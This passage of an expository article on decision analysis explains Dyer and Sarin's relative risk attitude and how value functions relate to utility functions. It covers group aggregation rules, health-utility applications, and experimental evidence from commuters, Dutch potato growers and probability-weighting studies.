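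Weights have the same effect. Suppose cost has a weight of 0.6, appearance has a weight of 0.4, and R is 1.39 on the scale of total value. Going from the worst cost to the best adds only 0.6 to total value, so on cost's own scale from 0 to 1 the coefficient is 0.6 × 1.39, or about 0.83. For appearance it is 0.4 × 1.39, or about 0.55. To convert cost's coefficient into appearance's, the analyst must divide it by the weight of cost and multiply it by the weight of appearance. If the analyst used 0.83 for appearance, the sure equivalent of an even chance of the best or worst appearance would be a score of 0.40 instead of 0.43. With weights of 0.9 for cost and 0.1 for appearance and the same R, the same mistake would give 0.35 instead of 0.48.

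Abbas describes a more general rule, developed with James Matheson, that also works when v is not additive. The gap between r and m on one attribute equals the gap on a second attribute multiplied by the number of units of the second that the person would give up for one more unit of the first.

The transfer works only if the person's attitude to risk in value is the same for both attributes. Dyer and Sarin conjectured that it would be, at least while the person is acting in the same role. It must be the same for someone whose u and v rank all combinations of cost and appearance alike, because u is then a single function of total value. Whether people's answers fit this pattern has to be tested empirically.

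### Groups

The same mathematics applies when the "attributes" are the interests of different people. In *Group Preference Aggregation Rules Based on Strength of Preference*, Dyer and Sarin (1979) studied rules that combine the members' value functions into a value function for the group, and related them to rules that combine utility functions. In a later working paper, they used relative risk attitude to show how strict the conditions are that members must meet for such rules to hold.

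If a group adds its members' values when there is no risk and their utilities when there is risk, every member must be relatively risk neutral. Suppose a group has two members, each with a weight of 0.5. Under the value rule, giving each member a value of 0.5 is as good as giving one member 1 and the other 0. If both members are relatively risk averse, with utility equal to the square root of value, the equal split scores 0.71 under the utility rule and the unequal one scores 0.5. The two rules therefore rank these riskless outcomes differently. They can agree on every riskless outcome only if each member's utility is a straight-line function of that member's value.

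Dyer and Sarin call this an extremely strong requirement. Harsanyi, who wanted u and v to coincide, would have found it acceptable. But a group that adds up its members' ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities cannot be sure that those utilities meet it.

Multiplicative rules are less restrictive. Let λ be the interaction constant in the group's value rule and k the one in its utility rule. Dyer and Sarin prove that every member must be relatively risk averse if λ is greater than k, relatively risk prone if λ is less than k, and relatively risk neutral if they are equal. The rules therefore cannot hold for a group with both relatively risk averse and relatively risk prone members. If the value rule is additive and only the utility rule is multiplicative, each member's relative risk attitude must also be constant, as with attributes, and the same size for everyone when measured in units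 of value to the group. These conditions are necessary for the rules but not sufficient.

The distinction between λ and k also changes how to interpret a group's concern for equity. In one lottery for a group of two, a coin toss gives both members their best outcome or both their worst. In a second lottery, the toss decides which member gets the best outcome and which gets the worst. Each member has the same chances in both lotteries, but in the first both always get the same result. Dyer and Sarin report that Harsanyi, and also Ralph Keeney and Craig Kirkwood, attributed a preference for the first lottery entirely to concern about equality in the final outcome.

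But suppose the group's value rule is additive with equal weights, so that λ is zero and the group does not care how a given total is divided. The shared-fate lottery then has an even chance of a total value of 1 or 0, while the other lottery always gives a total of 0.5. A group with k = 3 is relatively risk prone and prefers the shared fate, with an expected utility of 0.5 against 0.33. A group with k = −0.75 is relatively risk averse and prefers the second lottery, 0.67 to 0.5, even though it always leaves one member with the worst outcome. Neither preference reflects a concern for equality. To detect such a concern, an analyst should ask about sure outcomes, for instance whether the group prefers an equal split of value to an unequal split of the same total. Answering that question still requires someone to compare one member's gains with another's.

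### Applications

Analysts often use the first half of the procedure in practice. Smith and Dyer list applications that explicitly address whether value differences are meaningful, including the US Army's analysis for the 2005 round of base closures and a system for evaluating bids to Portugal's electricity transmission company. The clearest documented use of the second half, in which the analyst adds a risk attitude to measured values, is in health economics.

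The Health Utilities Index Mark 2 is a questionnaire-based measure of health, developed for use with children, that describes 24,000 possible health states by their levels on seven dimensions, such as mobility, emotion and pain. McCabe, Stevens and colleagues (2005) explain in *Health State Values for the HUI 2 descriptive system* that the index's developers interviewed 194 parents in Hamilton, Ontario, who rated health states on a scale drawn as a thermometer. For four states, the developers also obtained utilities with the standard gamble, in which parents judged what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be as good as living in the state for certain. They fitted a power curve to the average ratings and utilities of those four states and used it to convert the other ratings into utilities. According to McCabe and colleagues, this method assumes that ratings measure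 strength of preference, that relative risk attitude links a person's value function to their utility function, and that a power curve describes the link.

A power curve, u = v^a, represents the constant attitude to ratios of value that Dietrich considered, and so needs a natural zero. It does not represent a constant relative risk attitude in Dyer and Sarin's sense, because R = (1 − a)/v moves towards zero as value rises. Stevens, McCabe and Brazier (2006), in *Mapping between Visual Analogue Scale and Standard Gamble data*, tested the curve on British data for the same index. Its predictions were off by 0.135 on average, compared with 0.025 for a cubic curve. A cubic is more flexible and should fit better, but an error of 0.135 is large on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

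Some studies also suggest that the ratings show only the order of health states, not how strongly people prefer one to another. For these reasons McCabe and colleagues avoided the conversion. They asked 198 people in the UK to value a sample of 51 states directly with standard gambles, and used the answers to predict utilities for the 8,000 states that remain when fertility is left out. This method doesn't need v, but it can't separate how bad people think a condition is from how they feel about risking death to escape it.

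Klimack's (2002) dissertation on military decisions, *Robustness of Multiple Objective Decision Analysis Preference Functions*, offers a compromise for models with many attributes. Klimack's algorithm identifies the attributes for which the difference between a value function and a utility function matters to the decision. The analyst can then ask about gambles only for those attributes and use the easier value functions for the rest. This saves the decision maker time, but the resulting model no longer applies one risk attitude to total value, so it is best treated as an approximation.

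Some recent work still infers risk attitude from the utility curve of each attribute. *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method for choosing doses in early cancer trials, with utility functions for efficacy and toxicity. It treats a probability of efficacy below 0.5 as a loss and proposes a convex utility curve there to represent a risk-prone attitude. But the same curve would suit a clinician who is relatively risk-neutral, in Dyer and Sarin's sense, and thinks equal gains in efficacy matter more as the probability approaches 0.5.

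## What experiments and surveys found

Studies of managers have often found S-shaped utility functions, convex for losses and concave for gains. By the standard measure, these managers are risk-seeking for losses and risk-averse for gains. Dyer and Sarin conjectured that the value function itself is S-shaped around the status quo and that the relative risk attitude stays constant.

Suppose a gain of x has a value of √x and a loss of x has a value of −√x. Someone who is relatively risk neutral finds an even chance of gaining 100 or nothing as good as a sure gain of 25, and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing as bad as a sure loss of 25. Since the gambles average a gain of 50 and a loss of 50, this person looks risk averse for gains and risk prone for losses. Someone with a constant relative risk aversion of 0.05 would find the same gambles equivalent to a sure gain of about 19 and a sure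 loss of about 32. Both amounts are worse than the equal difference points of 25, but this person still counts as risk prone for losses on the standard measure.

Dyer and Sarin also conjectured that a person's relative risk attitude is the same for every attribute within one role. Transferring an attitude from cost to appearance depends on this conjecture. They expected the attitude to differ between roles, such as managing a company and investing one's own money.

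Any test of these ideas has to measure both u and v for the same people. Measuring them for one attribute can show whether the two functions differ and whether an exponential curve links them. Testing the S-shape conjecture also requires questions about both gains and losses, and testing the conjecture about attributes requires questions about more than one attribute.

### Laboratory comparisons

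Early experiments, several of which Fleisher reviews, found that u and v often differ. Amos Tversky found in 1967 that the two functions were not linearly related for eleven subjects, even for fairly trivial outcomes. The economist Maurice Allais reported both functions for four participants in a large 1952 experiment, and the functions differed for all four. In studies of job choice, Gregory Fischer rejected a linear relationship for five of ten people, and Imran Currim and Sarin found that u differed from v for 30 of 43. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* later used Fischer's data to examine the differences.

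A difference between u and v is weak evidence of a separate attitude to risk, because any two ways of measuring a curve may give somewhat different results. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, note that different ways of measuring u from lotteries have produced curves that differ from each other about as much as u has differed from v. A difference that follows a regular pattern, such as the exponential relation between u and v implied by a constant relative risk attitude, would be stronger evidence.

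Roman Krzysztofowicz looked for that pattern in 1983. As Fleisher describes the experiment, six water experts considered a season's releases from a reservoir. Krzysztofowicz measured one value function, for a season in which the supply matched the plan, and two utility functions, one for a season when the forecast and the announced release were both low and one for a season when both were high. A constant relative risk attitude fitted the answers within each decision, but three of the experts switched between relatively risk averse and relatively risk prone from one decision to the other.

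The experts had the same role and judged the same attribute in both decisions, so the switches are evidence against a fixed personal attitude to risk. Fleisher suggests that framing may have caused them, since most outcomes look like gains after a low forecast and like losses after a high one. Dyer and Sarin could accept this, because they expected value to depend on the status quo. Krzysztofowicz used a single value function for both decisions, so if the forecast changed how much the experts valued extra water, this would have looked like a change in their risk attitude. With only six people, the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

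In 1985, Robin Keller compared people's Pratt–Arrow and relative risk attitudes across several kinds of decision. Weber and Milliman report in *Perceived Risk Attitudes* that the two agreed in only a few cases, and that most people, though far from all, had risk-averse relative attitudes. They also report that people's relative attitudes were no more consistent across kinds of decision than their Pratt–Arrow attitudes. This is evidence against the conjecture about attributes, unless people saw themselves in a different role in each scenario.

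Weber and Milliman's experiment covered gains and losses. They interviewed 54 people from the University of Chicago who had commuted there by train, and asked them to imagine a 60-minute ride costing $3. To find v, they asked how much each person would pay for a ride 5 to 40 minutes faster or slower. This assumes that every dollar has the same value, which is reasonable for amounts close to a $3 fare. To find u, they asked what chance of a train 40 minutes faster would be as good as, say, an 80 per cent chance of one 20 minutes faster, and asked similar questions about slower trains. Two raters then judged the shape of each curve by eye.

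| Attitude | Standard, time saved | Standard, time lost | Relative, time saved | Relative, time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 13 | 19 | 24 | 22 |
| Prone | 25 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Neutral | 4 | 13 | 9 | 14 |
| Mixed | 12 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

These commuters do not fit the S-shape conjecture. On the standard measure they were most often risk prone for time saved and risk averse for time lost, the opposite of the usual pattern for money. Eleven people were relatively risk averse but looked risk prone about saving time because each further minute saved was worth more to them than the one before. A commuter might have little use for five extra minutes at home but a good deal of use for forty.

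The totals for relative attitude are similar for time saved and time lost, as a constant attitude would imply. But many people switched categories between the two, and only ten were relatively risk averse for both. Counting all four categories, 37 per cent of commuters had the same relative attitude for both, compared with 22 per cent on the standard measure. If the two classifications were unrelated, the totals in the table would still produce matches for about 30 per cent on the relative measure and 26 per cent on the standard one. So after adjusting for value, people were only slightly more consistent than chance would predict.

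### Farmers and price risk

Smidts (1990), in *Decision making under risk*, interviewed about 250 Dutch potato growers, who face real price risk, three times over two years. He measured their attitudes to price risk with lotteries and with conjoint measurement, which infers preferences from people's judgements of whole options, and their strength of preference with midvalues and ratings. The exponential link between u and v held in both years.

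More surprisingly, Smidts found in the later article on the same project that most of the farmers were relatively risk prone. Yet when Smidts modelled how they chose to sell their potatoes, nearly all came out as risk neutral or risk averse on the standard measure. The two findings are compatible if the farmers resemble the person in the earlier example who found a sure 36 as good as an even chance of 0 or 100. Such farmers would accept a guaranteed price below the average, but not as far below as the diminishing value of higher prices alone would imply.

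Smidts found no significant change in the potato growers' relative risk attitude as a group between the two years, but individual growers' results correlated only weakly from one year to the next. For the separate measurements of risk attitude and strength of preference, the correlations between years ranged from 0.19 to 0.45. Even at 0.45, one year's answers account for only about a fifth of the variation in the next year's. Different methods of measuring the same thing in the same year agreed about as poorly, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.49.

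Much of this instability seems to come from measurement error rather than changes in the farmers' preferences. When Smidts combined two methods to estimate and remove that error, the correlation between years rose to 0.82 for risk attitude and 0.61 for strength of preference. The underlying preferences may be fairly stable, even though a single interview measures them badly.

Relative risk attitude is especially sensitive to such errors because it depends on the difference between two imprecise answers. Suppose a farmer's true equal difference point is 50 and true certainty equivalent is 47. The relative risk premium is 3, so the farmer is mildly relatively risk averse. If the farmer gives 45 as the equal difference point in an interview, the premium becomes −2 and the farmer is classified as relatively risk prone, even though an error of five units would hardly alter a sketch of the value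 function.

Random errors of this kind should largely cancel out over hundreds of farmers, but errors in one direction will not. People tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale. If a list contains many low prices and few high ones, they may use most of the scale on the low prices, which would make v look more concave than it is and make people look relatively risk prone. Ratings could therefore have produced some of the proneness among the potato growers, although Smidts also asked for midvalues, which are less open to this objection.

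It is also unclear how much the farmers' risk attitudes mattered to their choices. In Smidts's thesis, a model that included each farmer's risk attitude predicted preferences among ways of selling potatoes only slightly better than a model based on expected value alone. Smidts attributes this to the many comparisons in which one option was better for anyone averse to risk, however strong the aversion.

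### Probability weighting

All these studies calculated u assuming that people weight outcomes by their stated probabilities. Wakker had suggested that the gap between u and v might disappear without that assumption. Abdellaoui and colleagues tested this using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose under risk. For gambles with two possible gains, prospect theory weights probabilities in the same way as the rank-dependent theory Wakker used. Earlier experiments had found that, on average, people give a one-third chance a weight of roughly one third but give a two-thirds chance a weight of only about 0.51.

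Suppose a person who weights chances in this way has v(x) = √x and no separate attitude to risk in value. A two-thirds chance of 100, and otherwise nothing, has a weighted value of 0.51 × 10 = 5.1, so the certainty equivalent is about 26. An analyst who assumes expected utility calculates an average value of 6.7, which corresponds to a sure 44, and concludes that the person is relatively risk averse, with a constant R of about 0.13. With that R, the predicted certainty equivalent for a one-third chance of 100 is about 4.6. The person will instead answer about 11, which is what relative risk neutrality implies, even though the outcomes are the same as in the first gamble.

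Abdellaoui and colleagues recruited 50 economics students in France and used the answers of 47. One set of questions measured utility in a way that does not depend on how people weight probabilities. A student named the amount t₁ that made a one-third chance of t₁, and otherwise 1,000 francs, as good as a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, and otherwise 2,000. If w is the weight that the student gives to a chance of one third, this answer implies

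w[u(t₁) − u(5,000)] = (1 − w)[u(2,000) − u(1,000)].

In the next question, t₁ replaced 5,000 and participants gave a higher amount, t₂. The right-hand side stayed the same, so the step from t₁ to t₂ added as much utility as the step from 5,000 to t₁, whatever the size of w. Continuing this way gave six equal steps in utility.

The students also chose amounts by introspection, without gambles, so that each step felt like as large an improvement as the step from 5,000 to t₁. The two methods gave similar results. On average, the second step ended at 11,002 francs with gambles and 11,482 by introspection, and the third ended at 14,244 with gambles and 15,076 by introspection. None of the differences was statistically significant.

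For 34 of the students, Abdellaoui and colleagues also measured utility from certainty equivalents. Gambles with a one-third chance of the better outcome gave a curve that agreed with the other two. Gambles with a two-thirds chance gave a clearly different curve under expected utility. When the researchers replaced two thirds with 0.51 in the calculation, all four methods agreed.

This seriously challenges the usual interpretation of relative risk attitude. If u matches v once the analysis allows for probability weighting, the curvature of U reflects how people treat probabilities and will change with the probabilities the analyst uses. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a similar finding for health by Peep Stalmeier and Thom Bezembinder, who asked people about the percentage of time they would suffer from migraine.

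The experiment does not show that u and v are identical for each person. Individual answers were too noisy to compare, so the researchers compared only group averages, and they applied the same average weights to everyone. The choices were hypothetical because they involved sums large enough for utility to curve. By the sixth step, the average amount from introspection was more than 3,000 francs higher than the one from gambles. A real difference of that size could easily go undetected in a sample of 47, and it points towards relative risk proneness, as in the survey of potato growers. The first two methods may also agree because, as Abdellaoui and colleagues point out, the gambles themselves encourage people to compare the sizes of improvements. The certainty equivalents are better evidence in this respect because those questions have a different form.

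The usual pattern of probability weighting also does not easily explain why a majority of the farmers would be relatively risk prone. People typically give the better outcome of an even-chance gamble a weight below one half, which lowers their certainty equivalents and makes them look relatively risk averse. The farmers' result would need some other explanation, such as unusual weighting, ratings that exaggerate the curvature of v, or a real taste for price risk.

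### Preference for perceived risk

Weber and Milliman looked for a stable attitude using a different measure, which they call perceived risk attitude. They classified people by whether they chose the option they themselves thought riskier, because people may disagree about which of two options is riskier, or change their minds as circumstances change. This measure adjusts choices for the person's own view of the risk, whereas Dyer and Sarin's adjusts them for the value of the outcomes.

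The commuters compared 12 pairs of trains that would save time and 12 pairs that would lose it. In each pair the average arrival times were about equal, but one train's time was more variable. In one pair, for example, one train had a 30 per cent chance of arriving 40 minutes early and otherwise saved nothing, while the other was equally likely to save 10 or 15 minutes. The commuters said which train they preferred and, at a different point in the interview, which they thought was "riskier", a term Weber and Milliman left undefined.

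When the trains were slower than usual, 85 per cent of the judgements named the more variable train as riskier. When the trains were faster, 34 per cent named the less variable one, apparently because some commuters saw a risk in missing the chance of a large saving. In most of these cases, the commuters preferred the more variable train. The standard measure would count that choice as risk prone, although they saw it as the safer option.

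On this measure, 76 per cent of commuters had the same attitude to savings and losses of time. Given the totals in each category, only about 35 per cent would match by chance, so this is much stronger evidence of a stable attitude than the relative measure provided. The scoring raised the figure somewhat, because Weber and Milliman classed people as averse or prone only if at least 10 of their 12 choices fitted that label, and classed everyone else as neutral. However, consistency rose to 87 per cent when they used a less strict rule.

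In a second experiment, 24 graduate students with stock market experience invested in six fictitious companies. The researchers arranged the prices so that each student mostly made money in one session and mostly lost it in the other. From one period to the next, the students kept the same investment 55 per cent of the time when they were winning and 30 per cent when they were losing. Their ratings of the stocks' riskiness also changed, but most students had the same attitude to perceived risk in both sessions.

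People given no definition of risk may call an option risky partly because they dislike it, which could explain this stability. Someone who did this consistently would seem averse to perceived risk in every setting, whatever their attitude to uncertainty. To predict a choice with the measure, an analyst would also have to ask for new judgements of risk in each decision. If people had a constant relative risk attitude, the analyst could combine it with just their value function and the probabilities.
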